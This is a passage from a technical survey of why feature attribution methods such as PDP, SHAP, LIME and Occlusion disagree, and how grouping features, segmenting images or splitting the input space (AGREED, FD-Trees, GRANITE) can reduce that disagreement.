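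Both effects in the loss take little computation to estimate. Putting the group's values from row a into row b changes the model's output, and recording this change for every pair among N rows gives an N by N grid. Averaging the grid over b gives the pure effect for row a. Averaging over a gives the mean change when row b's own values are replaced, which is the full effect for row b with the sign reversed. PyFD, the software package in Laberge's thesis, calculates the importance scores for PDP and PFI from a single grid in this way. Because a and b come from the same rows, sampling error alone does not make a groupwise additive model appear to have interactions.

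To test a merger, AGREED needs a similar grid for the two groups together. The number of grids grows with the square of the number of features d, so the number of model evaluations is of order d²N², where N is the number of rows. Laberge and Ahmad use between 50 and 1,000 rows. Merging 16 features into one group takes at most 136 grids, or 340,000 model evaluations with 50 rows and 136 million with 1,000.

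### Why the loss compares pure and full effects

Any two attribution methods have a gap, so AGREED could have used another pair. Laberge and Ahmad narrow the choice by requiring three properties:

- The loss is 0 if the model is groupwise additive.
- Merging a group that is already additive with the others leaves the loss unchanged.
- If the features are independent, merging groups never raises the loss.

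The gap between pure and full effects has the first property by the agreement theorem. For the second, suppose that group A interacts with nothing and the user merges it with group B. A's gap was 0, and the merged group has the same gap as B had, so the sum stays the same. An average over groups would not have this property, because it would divide the same total by fewer groups.

The third property rules out many pairs of methods. The earlier formula for the average gap between pure and full effects extends to any two methods with weights w and w′, again for independent features:

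gap = the sum over between-group interactions of k × (w(k) − w′(k))² × (variance of the interaction)

where k is again the number of groups that the interaction touches. The factor in front of the variance depends on the pair of rules:

| Pair of rules | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Banzhaf value and full effect | 3.06 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value and full effect | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
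| Pure effect and Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pure effect and Banzhaf value | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf values | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |

A merger can only reduce k, and once k reaches 1 the interaction lies within a group and contributes nothing. In the first three rows, the factor falls as k falls. In the next two, it rises until the last merger removes the interaction. For x₁x₂x₃, merging two of the features increases the disagreement between ArchAttribute and SHAP, so a greedy search that compared these two methods might stop there. The last row has a different defect because it does not detect interactions between two groups, however large those interactions are.

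That leaves three pairs, all of which include the full effect. The pair of pure and full effects takes the least computation, since it doesn't require averaging over many sets of groups.

The data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues cared about rankings and not about scale, which is a possible reason to prefer the correlation between two methods' scores to the squared gap. But correlation can rise after a pointless merger. In the four-feature example, the pure effects are 1, 2, 0 and 3 and the full effects are 13, 20, 18 and 3, which gives a correlation of −0.65. Merging features 2 and 3, which interact strongly, raises it to 0.62. Merging features 3 and 4 instead raises it to 0.92, although feature 4 interacts with nothing. That merger leaves the squared gap unchanged at 792.

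Correlation is even less useful when only two groups remain, because it is always 1 or −1 unless a method gives both groups the same score. With the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3}, the correlation is 1 even though each group's full effect exceeds its pure effect by 12.

The third property of AGREED's loss assumes independent features. Most real tables have correlated columns, so merging features can sometimes raise the loss. Because the loss uses marginal draws, it also doesn't measure the separate disagreement that *GRANITE* traces to correlated features.

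### Other ways to find groups

Laberge and Ahmad compared AGREED with three other grouping procedures, PAIRWISE, RECURSIVE and IGREEDY, on synthetic functions with a known partition. AGREED, PAIRWISE and RECURSIVE all recovered the true groups. This confirms that merging by the gap finds the correct partition when one exists, but it gives no reason to prefer AGREED to PAIRWISE or RECURSIVE.

Differences are more likely on trained models. In a synthetic function, two features either interact or they don't, so a procedure can join every pair with a detectable interaction. In a trained model, almost all features may interact slightly, and the same procedure would chain them into one large group. AGREED is less prone to this because it starts with the largest gap and can stop when the remaining gaps are small.

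A greedy search can still produce larger groups than necessary. An example is f = 4x₁x₂ + 5x₂x₃ + 4x₃x₄ with independent standard normal features. The three interactions have variances of 16, 25 and 16, so the loss starts at 2 × 57 = 114. AGREED first merges features 2 and 3, which leaves a loss of 64, and then adds feature 1 or 4, which leaves 32. With a threshold of 50, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} would have been enough, but AGREED cannot reach them because it never undoes the first merger.

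Archipelago, the system by Tsang and colleagues that includes ArchAttribute, also merges interacting features. It tests every pair of features twice, once with the remaining features at their baseline values and once with them at their input values. The second test detects x₁x₂x₃ even when the baseline is all zeros. Archipelago then takes the strongest pairs and merges those that share a feature. In the film review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", for example, three pairs that share the word "bad" would form one group of four words.

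In practice, Archipelago and AGREED differ mainly in how they treat the interactions their groups leave out. Archipelago scores its groups by their pure effects, so the scores don't reflect those interactions at all. AGREED recalculates the gap after every merger, so the user knows how much disagreement remains. However, Archipelago forms its groups for one prediction at a time, which suits a user who wants to know about a particular sentence or loan applicant and does not need one partition for the whole dataset.

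### Results on the marketing data

The main test on real data uses records of about 45,000 telephone calls by a Portuguese bank. The models use 16 features, such as the customer's age and the month of the call, to predict whether the customer will agree to a term deposit. Laberge and Ahmad trained two kinds of model. One was an ensemble of boosted trees, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees and can learn interactions among many features. The other was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one learned curve per feature and, in the version used here, a learned table for some pairs of features.

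As AGREED merged groups, the gap between PDP and PFI narrowed. Gaps between other pairs of methods, such as PDP and SHAP, also narrowed overall, although AGREED does not use SHAP scores to choose its groups. Three faithfulness metrics that had ranked the methods differently (sensitivity-1, infidelity and SWF) all moved towards 0.

The theory predicts much of this. The weights of any two methods differ by at most 1, so with independent features no pair of methods can have a larger average squared gap than the pure and full effects. Reducing that gap therefore lowers the upper bound on all the others. The experiment is still useful because the bank's features are not independent, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. But any series of mergers, even a random one, ends with a single group and no disagreement. A downward curve is therefore weaker evidence for AGREED than a comparison between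 partitions with the same number of groups would be.

Laberge's thesis gives exact figures for the same dataset from an earlier version of the approach, in which Laberge chose the groups by hand. It measures interactions by the Cost of Exclusion (CoE), the average squared error from replacing the model with the sum of its main effects, as a percentage of the output's variance. For independent features, the CoE counts each interaction once and AGREED's loss counts it k times. If all the interactions are between pairs of features, the loss is twice the average squared error in the CoE, so both rank partitions in the same order.

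Laberge trained an explainable boosting machine and found that PDP, SHAP and PFI disagreed about the month, the day of the month and the type of contact, which is mobile phone, landline or unknown. Merging day and month reduced the CoE by more than half:

| Share of output variance (%) | Separate features | Day and month merged |
|---|---|---|
| Month alone | 18.3 | |
| Day alone | 1.3 | |
| Day × month | 8.6 | |
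| Day and month as a group | | 14.8 |
| Month × contact type | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Month × call duration | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| CoE | 37.76 | 17.78 |

In the right-hand column, the last two interactions involve the whole group of day and month. If the features were independent, the merged group would account for 18.3 + 1.3 + 8.6 = 28.2% of the variance. Because the features are correlated, it accounts for only 14.8%, less than the month alone, so the effect of the month and its interaction with the day must partly cancel each other out in the actual calls.

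Laberge merged day and month because together they form a date. AGREED's rule would probably have merged month with contact type (the type of telephone) instead, because on these figures month has the largest gap and contact type is its strongest partner. Merging these two would leave interactions of 8.6 and 2.6, compared with 14.5 and 2.6 after merging day and month. The methods would then agree more closely, but few people at the bank would recognise month and contact type as one thing.

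A user can avoid this trade-off because AGREED can start from any partition. Merging day and month at the start would keep the date together, and the algorithm would then probably add the contact type. Someone who knows the data can set the obvious groups first and leave the rest to the algorithm.

Attribution methods can disagree on individual rows even when their average disagreement is low. Laberge found an example in a second dataset, which contains about 17,000 hourly records of bicycle rentals. Another remedy had already reduced the CoE from 30% to 9%, but PDP and SHAP still gave humidity opposite signs for three rows with a recorded humidity of 0. All the rows with this value came from one rainy day, 10 March 2011, and Laberge suspects a recording error. So few rows have little effect on the dataset average, but someone who asks about a prediction for that day would get conflicting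 explanations.

### Interactions among many features

Laberge and Ahmad found that grouping had a clearer effect on the explainable boosting machine than on boosted trees with interactions among many features. The formula for the loss explains why. One merger removes a pairwise interaction, but removing an interaction among four features takes three mergers, which lower its factor in the loss from 4 to 3, then 2, then 0. The first two mergers remove only half of its contribution and already put up to three features in one group.

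Boosted trees can also have more interaction to remove. In Laberge's cross-validation on the marketing data, they had a CoE of 72.5%, compared with 37% for the explainable boosting machine. Their predictions were hardly better, with an F1 score of 54.5% against 54%. (The F1 score is a measure of accuracy for data in which one outcome is rare; here, 89% of the calls ended in refusal.)

Grouping therefore works best on explainable boosting machines, where users have the least need for it. These models already store their pairwise interactions as tables, which a user can display without any attribution method. The evidence for grouping is weaker for models with no readable parts, which are the harder and more important case.

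A simulated model in Laberge's thesis illustrates the difficulty. It returns x₁x₂ if x₃ is at least 0, and 2x₄x₅ otherwise. Without groups, the CoE is 160%, which can exceed 100% because some features are correlated. Merging x₁ with x₂ and x₄ with x₅ reduces it to 45%. PDP and PFI still rank x₃ and the group {1, 2} differently, because x₃ determines which product the model returns and so interacts with both groups. Adding x₃ to {4, 5} would remove its larger interaction, which accounts for 37.7% of the variance, and leave one that accounts for 7.3%. Removing that one too would require putting all five features in a single group.

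The bicycle data contain a similar case. In a boosted-tree model, PDP gave no importance to whether the day was a working day, while SHAP ranked this feature fourth and PFI ranked it second. They disagreed mainly because the hour of the day interacts strongly with the working-day feature, and less strongly with temperature and year. Laberge decided against merging all four features because a group that large might be hard to interpret.

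That decision seems right for the four-feature group, but merging only hour and working day would remove the largest source of disagreement and still give a group that is easy to understand. By Laberge's measure, the interaction between these two features was more than three times as strong as the next strongest.

### What a merged group hides

A group's score does not show the effects of the individual features in it. Consider f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ + x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The pure effects are 10 and −10 and the full effects are 11 and −9, so the methods nearly agree. If the threshold is low enough, AGREED merges the two features and every method gives the group a score of 1. The merger removes a disagreement of one unit on each feature, but it also hides two opposite effects that are ten times as large. It is better to set the threshold relative to the sizes of the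 scores, so that the search stops before such a merger.

The loss of detail is most serious when a question concerns a single feature. If AGREED merges race with postcode because the two interact, an auditor cannot tell from the group's score how much the model relies on race. The auditor would still have to score race by itself, even though the methods disagree about it.

For other purposes, a plot can restore much of the detail. A group's joint effect is its pure effect at every combination of its features' values, averaged over the rest of the data. This gives the usual partial dependence curve for one feature and a surface, which can be drawn as a heatmap, for two. Laberge plotted the joint effect of day and month on a 31-by-12 grid, with one heatmap for calls with a known contact type and another for calls where it was unknown. The predictions dropped sharply in the summer months only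 when the contact type was unknown, which a single score for the date could not have shown.

The grid also has cells for six dates that never occur, such as 31 April, and the model returns an output for each of them. A reader has to know which cells to ignore, and should also distrust cells with very few calls. The group scores don't involve impossible dates, because a group takes its day and month from the same call. If day and month are separate features, marginal draws can combine the 31st with April.

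Heatmaps stop being practical after two or three features. If the third feature has only a few categories, a reader can still compare one heatmap per category. In the bicycle data, merging just hour and working day requires two curves, each over 24 hours, but the four-feature group would require 96 temperature curves, one for every combination of 24 hours, two years and two types of day. With four numerical features and ten values of each, the joint effect has 10,000 values, which no ordinary chart can display legibly.

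Herbinger's doctoral thesis at LMU Munich discusses importance scores and effect plots for groups of features as ways to simplify explanations that would otherwise overwhelm the reader. For a large group, one option is to combine the features into one or two weighted sums and plot the output against these. This makes the plot readable, but the reader has to interpret the weighted sums, and the plot does not show interactions that the sums fail to capture.

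To test whether merged groups help users, researchers could show some people separate scores and others group scores with joint plots, then ask everyone to predict how the model's output would change when a feature changes. People might predict less accurately with the groups even if every attribution method agreed on the scores.

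## Experiments on images: fixed patches, superpixels and merged patches

The bank's table has 16 named features, and an analyst can easily see that day and month belong together. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and the file doesn't mark which ones form an eye. Users therefore group the pixels with a grid or a segmentation algorithm. Neither method takes the classifier into account, so the groups often split the parts of the image that the classifier responds to.

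### An eye cut by a grid line

Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its eye and nose. Let x₁ and x₂ be the left and right halves of the eye and x₃ the nose, each 1 if visible and 0 if masked, and let the score for "dog" be

f = 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃ + 5x₁x₂x₃

The eye adds 4 if both halves are visible, the nose adds 3, and the whole eye and nose together add another 5 because they form a face. If one patch contains the whole eye, 4x₁x₂ is a within-group interaction, and the methods divide only the 5 between groups. If a grid line runs through the eye, 4x₁x₂ also becomes a between-group interaction, and 5x₁x₂x₃ spans three groups instead of two.

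| Partition | Group | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye in one patch | eye | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| | nose | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Eye cut in two | left half | 0 | 3.67 | 9 |
| | right half | 0 | 3.67 | 9 |
| | nose | 3 | 4.67 | 8 |

When the eye lies within one patch, all three attribution rules rank it above the nose. When the grid splits the eye across patches, ArchAttribute gives the eye no attribution and ranks the nose first. SHAP also ranks the nose first, while Occlusion still ranks the eye first. Moving the grid a few pixels could therefore reverse two of the three rankings.

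Superpixels can also split features that interact. For example, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour may well separate an eye's dark pupil from its lighter surround. Small patches make the disagreement worse because the same object spans more groups. If a classifier needs all of an object that covers 16 patches, Occlusion gives each patch the whole interaction, SHAP gives each patch 1/16 of it, and the Banzhaf value gives each patch 1/32,768 of it.

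### What the network does with a masked photograph

Few classifiers are trained on photographs masked with black squares. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* shows that models systematically produce unreliable probabilities for masked inputs, and proves that this lowers the quality of the explanations. It proposes ReCalX, a method that recalibrates the model's probabilities for these inputs.

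The colour of the mask also matters. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tries eight fill colours for LIME on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the average colour of the superpixel and the average colour of its neighbours. LIME does not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel with any of them. A plain fill can fail because it resembles what it covers, or because the superpixel's outline reveals what was there. The paper's own method, which fills the masked area with realistic content, does find the band-aid. The paper tests only this photograph, chosen because LIME's default failed on it, but the two causes of failure could occur in any photograph.

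Converting raw scores to probabilities also creates interactions. Suppose the raw score for a class is −4 with everything masked, and each of two patches adds 3, with no interaction. The logistic function turns the raw scores −4, −1, −1 and 2 into probabilities of 0.02, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88. The interaction between the patches is then 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.36. Interactions measured on probabilities therefore come partly from the network and partly from the logistic function, which a user can leave out by explaining the raw score.

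### Evidence that patches interact

In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) made an early attempt to locate interactions between patches. They masked each patch at random with probability ½ and used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly a network's output depended on each patch and each pair of patches. HSIC is 0 if two quantities are independent. With these masks, a patch's score is proportional to a squared distance between the distribution of outputs when the patch is visible and the distribution when it is hidden. A pair's score compares the outputs when both patches are visible or both are hidden with the outputs when exactly one is visible.

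In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair, while the highest-scoring single patch, the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. In three other pictures, of a snake, skiers on a mountain and a roof, the strongest pair scored between a third and three-fifths as much as the strongest patch. Novello and colleagues picked the four pictures by hand because not every image has significant interactions, so the results don't show how common strong interactions are.

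The pair score also differs from the interaction terms m(T) because it can be above 0 when two patches do not interact, which weakens the puma result. Suppose two patches each add 1 to the output and do not interact. The output is 0 when both are hidden, 2 when both are visible and 1 when exactly one is visible. The average is 1 whether or not the patches are in the same state, but the distributions differ. Novello and colleagues used a version of HSIC that compares whole distributions, so their pair score is above 0 for this additive model. The whiskers may well interact, but showing that they do so in the sense that makes attribution methods disagree would require the four values v(∅), v({i}), v({j}) and v({i, j}).

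The more recent *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) contains better evidence, although its purpose was different. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes, and ran LIME on its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They report R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs on masked pages that LIME's linear model explains. If the network were groupwise additive on those pages, R² would be 1. It was 0.51 for a grid of 4 by 4 patches, 0.39 for Quickshift superpixels and 0.22 for SLIC, which groups pixels by colour and position into compact regions.

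A simple case gives these numbers a scale. If the output is a single product of k groups, and every mask is equally likely and has equal weight, then

R² = k / (2^k − 1)

This is 0.67 for two groups, 0.43 for three, 0.27 for four and 0.16 for five. Telnoff and colleagues gave nearly complete pages more weight, but for 16 patches this has about the same effect as showing each patch with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. The linear model fits the SLIC pages about as badly as it would fit a product of four or five superpixels. Some of the misfit must come from using probabilities, but a network with only weak interactions between superpixels would be unlikely to produce a misfit this large.

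Patches can also interact by being redundant. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes this for satellite and aerial images, where a class such as forest may cover much of the picture. Occlusion fails if its mask is smaller than the forest, because the remaining trees are enough for the network to recognize the class. LIME spreads importance almost equally over the superpixels and underestimates all of them, which the paper attributes to LIME's penalty on large coefficients.

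Redundancy lowers LIME's scores even without a penalty. If any one of 20 patches is enough to recognise the forest, each patch has a Banzhaf value of 1/524,288, and LIME would return an almost blank map.

### Keeping the model and changing the groups

Telnoff and colleagues kept the network and LIME's settings the same and changed only the segmentation. Besides the two superpixel algorithms and the grid, they used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, alone or with a grid over the rest of the page.

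Stability in the table below is the average rank correlation between repeated LIME runs with different random masks. For insertion, the researchers started from a fully masked page, restored the regions from most to least important and averaged the network's output after each step, so higher is better. For deletion, they started from the complete page and masked the regions in the same order, so lower is better. The last column adds the two scores.

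| Segmentation | Stability | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion + deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
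| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Finer grids made LIME less stable, mostly because more regions require more masks. When Telnoff and colleagues increased the number of masks from 100 to 8,000, stability rose, but more slowly for segmentations with many regions. R² fell and then rose slightly as the grid got finer. A linear model with hundreds of coefficients can fit some of the noise in its sample, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the network is more additive over small regions.

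The last column has a use that Telnoff and colleagues do not mention. If a model is groupwise additive, then for any set S of groups

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) + v(∅)

Insertion averages v(S) as S grows from nothing to the whole page, and deletion averages v(N∖S) for the same sets. If both tests use the same mask colour and the regions in S don't interact with the rest, the two scores add up to v(N) + v(∅) for every segmentation and ranking. With the same mask colour, any shortfall is the average of the interactions between the regions in S and the rest.

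The sum is 0.15 for Quickshift, 0.72 for the 4 × 4 grid and 0.80 for the text boxes alone, although the network and the pages are the same in every row. With Quickshift, the network's output for the class falls soon after the first superpixels are masked and recovers only when nearly all of them are restored. Quickshift's low deletion score is therefore weak evidence that LIME found the important superpixels, since masking others first might have lowered the output just as fast.

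"Text boxes only" has the best insertion and deletion scores, but the comparison may be unfair because its features exclude the page around the text. If that area stays visible throughout, the network always receives the page layout. Adding the rest of the page as a single extra region cuts the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. The fill colour was black, so hiding that region turns most of a white page black, a much bigger change than hiding a line of print.

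Whether LIME exposed a known flaw also depended on the segmentation. Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that differ by class, and networks use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39.

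Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of SLIC, which merges the small code with the background and so dilutes its score. The algebra does not support that explanation. LIME masks each superpixel as a whole, so a superpixel that contains the entire code gets the code's full contribution, plus any positive or negative contribution from the background. Blank paper that doesn't affect the network's output would not lower that score. Splitting the code across superpixels would dilute its score, however. If the network can read the code only when three superpixels are all visible, the code adds just a quarter of its effect to the Banzhaf value of each superpixel. The black fill may also have given blank areas high scores.

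Segmentation also matters for natural photographs. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7 by 7 grid with 49 SLIC superpixels on three convolutional networks, using five rules for turning the outputs into scores. The segmentation affected the quality of the explanations more than the rule did. Both partitions have 49 groups, so the number of groups cannot explain the difference. But two rules can reach the same average quality with very different maps, so a small effect of the rule on quality doesn't mean that the rules agree.

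*O-Shap*, which uses scores based on the Shapley value, compares example heatmaps made with no grouping, rectangles, SLIC and its own segments. The rectangles give coarse maps that cross the outlines of objects, and SLIC scatters the scores. The paper's numerical tests compare complete methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the segmentation. They also mainly reward maps that match where people have marked the object, so a correct map would score badly if the classifier relied on something else in the image, such as a fence. O-Shap has the best overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the object, at 0.34 against 0.28 for ordinary SHAP, but it does worse than SHAP on a test that uses bounding boxes, at 0.47 against 0.61.

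No segmentation suits every purpose. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) recommends coarse grids for cues that spread over the image and fine grids for small cues, although fine grids add noise. For brain scans it also uses regions from an anatomical atlas, which are easy to interpret but are fixed in advance, regardless of what the network has learned.

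### AGREED on photographs

Laberge and Ahmad use the network's interactions to determine the groups. For images, AGREED starts from a grid of small square patches and uses the same loss and merging rule as for tables, with two changes. It works on one photograph and one baseline image at a time, and it merges only adjacent patches, so every group is a single connected region.

The test for a pair of patches i and j uses an equal mixture of the photograph and the baseline in place of the rows of a table. With only these two images, it comes down to measuring the interaction twice, once on the blank image and once in the complete photograph:

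v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v(N∖{j}) + v(N∖{i, j})

The results are 4 and 9 for the two halves of the dog's eye, and 0 and 5 for half an eye and the nose. AGREED merges the two halves of the eye, which lowers the loss from 9² + 9² + 5² = 187 to 5² + 5² = 50.

Merging only adjacent patches also saves computation. A grid of 16 by 16 patches has 32,640 pairs, but only 480 of them share an edge. A single patch chosen for merging has at most four neighbours to test, although a merged group may have many more.

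Laberge and Ahmad tested the image version on MiniImageNet, a small selection from the ImageNet photographs, with the networks VGG16, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt. They compared AGREED's groups with fixed grids and Quickshift superpixels of the same mean size. AGREED's groups had the lowest average disagreement between methods and the lowest infidelity.

If two ways of dividing a photograph into groups have the same mean group size, they also have the same number of groups. The result therefore can't be explained by AGREED having fewer groups, an explanation the marketing experiment did not rule out. The infidelity result is more informative than the disagreement result, because AGREED chooses its groups to reduce one form of disagreement.

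Groupings with the same mean group size can still contain very unequal groups. With 256 patches in 100 groups, the mean is 2.56 patches whether all the groups are about that size or one has 157 patches and the other 99 have one each. In the unequal case, the attribution methods could agree because a single group covers 61% of the photograph. A user would learn little from that, so the size of the largest group matters as much as the mean. The baselines were also fairly weak, because neither grids nor Quickshift uses the network. Archipelago, which also tests pairs of features on the blank and the complete input, would have been a stronger baseline.

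O-Shap does use the network's outputs to merge segments, but by a different rule. It shows the network one segment at a time, with the rest masked, and joins neighbouring segments that give similar outputs. Half an eye gives 0 by itself, and so does a patch of empty sky, so the rule gives no more reason to join the two halves of the eye than to join one half to the sky. The paper's proof that the merged segments stay consistent assumes that a merged segment's output is about the average of its parts' outputs. This assumption fails for the eye, whose halves each give 0 alone but give 4 together.

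### Where merged patches fall short

AGREED's guarantee that merging never raises the loss does not carry over from tables to photographs. The proof assumes independent features and averages over many inputs, and a single photograph with a single baseline satisfies neither condition. Positive and negative interactions can then cancel. In the earlier example with 6(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄), every feature has a gap of 0 at the input, so AGREED would stop immediately and leave four interactions between groups.

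A second limit is that AGREED merges only neighbouring patches, so it can't group separate parts of an image without including the patches between them. The puma's whiskers, for example, are on opposite sides of its muzzle. If they interact with each other but not with the muzzle, testing neighbouring patches won't lead the search across it. The same problem arises with scattered areas of forest and with the corners of the roof in Novello and colleagues' example. Dropping the rule about neighbours would let such patches merge, but the search would take longer and users would have to interpret groups scattered across the photograph.

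*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) searches for minimal sets of patches instead of dividing the image into groups. Each set gives a prediction almost as confident as the complete image does. One image can have many such sets, and the patches in a set need not touch. This method suits a user who wants to know which patches are enough for the prediction, but it doesn't give each patch a score.

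Groups found for one photograph do not carry over to the next. The muzzle may be one group in the first picture and part of a larger group with some fence in the second. An auditor who wants to know how often a classifier relies on fences therefore has to run the search on each of a thousand photographs, and still can't average the resulting group scores. This problem doesn't arise with brain scans divided into atlas regions, because every scan has the same anatomy, but there is no such atlas for holiday photographs.

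The groups also depend on the baseline image. A partition that removes the interactions measured against a black image may not remove all of those measured against a blurred copy of the photograph. The band-aid example also suggests that if a fill colour fails to hide an object, all the methods can agree on a score that is too low.

### Averaging the maps instead

Other researchers keep the regions fixed and combine or compare the maps. Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, proposes AGREE (unrelated to AGREED), which averages several attribution methods and gives more weight to those whose scores change little between similar inputs.

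In a separate experiment on recognising pain in newborns, Pirie compared maps of where people look with attributions from Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which scores areas of an image using a network's internal activations. Agreement was higher over predefined regions of the face, such as the nose and mouth, than over single pixels. Pirie bases the use of regions on the regional explanations of Laberge and colleagues, but their regions are subsets of the possible inputs, such as all working days in the bicycle data, rather than areas of an image.

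Averaging over an area can raise agreement without changing any interaction. Suppose two maps share the same score for each region, and each also has independent random noise at every pixel, with 99 times the variance of the shared score. Their correlation over pixels is 0.01. After averaging over regions of 1,000 pixels, it is 1/(1 + 99/1000), or about 0.91. Averaging reduces disagreement caused by noise, but ArchAttribute and Occlusion would still disagree about half an eye, however much their scores were averaged within a patch.

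Xu and colleagues, whose average of ten methods did worse than the best single one, state that such combinations assume each method's ranking of the patches is a noisy copy of one true ranking, with large errors less likely than small ones. For their voting rules, they therefore kept only as many of the top methods as fitted this pattern. The same filter helped on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, where the combinations scored 0.48 or 0.49 and the best single method scored 0.52 (lower is better).

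However, the advantage depends on the measure. On a second measure for ImageNet, which uses changes in the network's predictions instead of its accuracy, the best single method scored 0.34, better than the filtered combinations, which scored between 0.37 and 0.43 (lower is again better).

The weights also give a reason to doubt that there is a true ranking for the methods to copy. Averaging ArchAttribute, SHAP and Occlusion produces another rule, which gives each group the fraction

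(0 + 1/k + 1) / 3

of an interaction among k groups. For the dog, this rule gives each half of the eye 4.22 and the nose 5.22. These scores add up to 13.67, although the output rises by only 12. Adding a second method that removes one patch at a time would raise the fraction, and Xu and colleagues' ten methods do include both Occlusion and the closely related Feature Ablation. The consensus therefore depends on which methods someone happened to include, and the eye is still in two pieces.

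## Experiments with other remedies: splitting the input space, reporting interactions, changing the model

Merging features removes a disagreement by making the scores coarser. Researchers have also tried remedies that keep every feature separate. They have explained the model in one region of its inputs at a time, given each interaction its own score, and trained models whose explanations disagree less.

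### Splitting the input space

The model with a switch, from the section on algebra, returns x₀ if x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise. Merging features makes the methods agree here only if all three go into one group, because x₁ interacts with both of the others. Laberge and colleagues instead split the input space at x₁ = 0 and explain each half separately. In the half where x₁ is at least 0, the model returns x₀, so it has no interactions.

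The cut works because it also restricts the baseline. If replacement values come from the whole dataset, they can flip the switch. If they come from the same half as the input, they can't. For the input x₀ = 0.8, x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0, with independent features between −1 and 1, the scores are:

| Replacement values from | x₀, pure | x₀, full | x₁, pure | x₁, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole dataset | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
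| the half with x₁ at least 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The switch now scores 0 in both halves, although it determines which of the other features the model uses. That information now appears in the description of the regions, so anyone who reads only the scores will miss it.

Laberge and colleagues find the cuts with an algorithm called FD-Trees (functional decomposition trees). It tries thresholds on the features that interact most, makes the cut that leaves the least interaction in the two parts, and repeats the search inside each part. It can measure interaction with the Cost of Exclusion or the gap between PDP and PFI. Both come from the same kind of grid of model outputs that AGREED uses, and the algorithm needs to compute the grids only once. For the model with the switch, it cut at x₁ = 0.02.

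A fall in disagreement is weak evidence by itself, because inputs in a small region resemble one another, which shrinks all the effects and therefore the gaps between them. Laberge and colleagues found that even random cuts reduced disagreement. They therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output, on 60 random forests and boosted-tree models trained on six tables. The regression trees produced the smallest scores, but FD-Trees left the least disagreement.

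On census data, where the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, every FD-Tree for a random forest first split married from unmarried people. PDP and SHAP then agreed much better about age and education. The split also showed that being older lowered the prediction for married people but not for unmarried people, a difference the overall scores had obscured.

*GRANITE* generalises this approach. The user chooses which gap to reduce, such as that between full and pure effects or between conditional and marginal scores, and the algorithm grows a decision tree that reduces it. A pruning step removes splits that reduce the gap too little. The main test used the hourly bicycle rental data, with regions learned on one part and gaps measured on another. The table gives the remaining gap as a percentage of its original size.

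| Gap | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure local effects | boosted trees | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Full and pure local effects | neural network | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| Full and pure local effects | random forest | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| Conditional and marginal pure effects | boosted trees | 36 | 16 | 11 |

A tree of depth 3 has up to eight regions. These percentages were not compared with those from a random tree, so some of the fall to 4% may come from the general shrinking of effects that comes with splitting. The regions still make sense. For the boosted trees, the algorithm split on working day and hour, and the curve for hour then peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Merging hour with working day would show almost the same pattern.

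The last row of the table concerns a cause of disagreement that merging with marginal draws does not address. The working-day column adds no information to the columns for day of the week and holidays. PFI ranks it second because the model uses it, while conditional PFI gives it no importance because the other two columns can replace it. In the regions *GRANITE* finds for this gap, both methods give the working-day column a score near 0.

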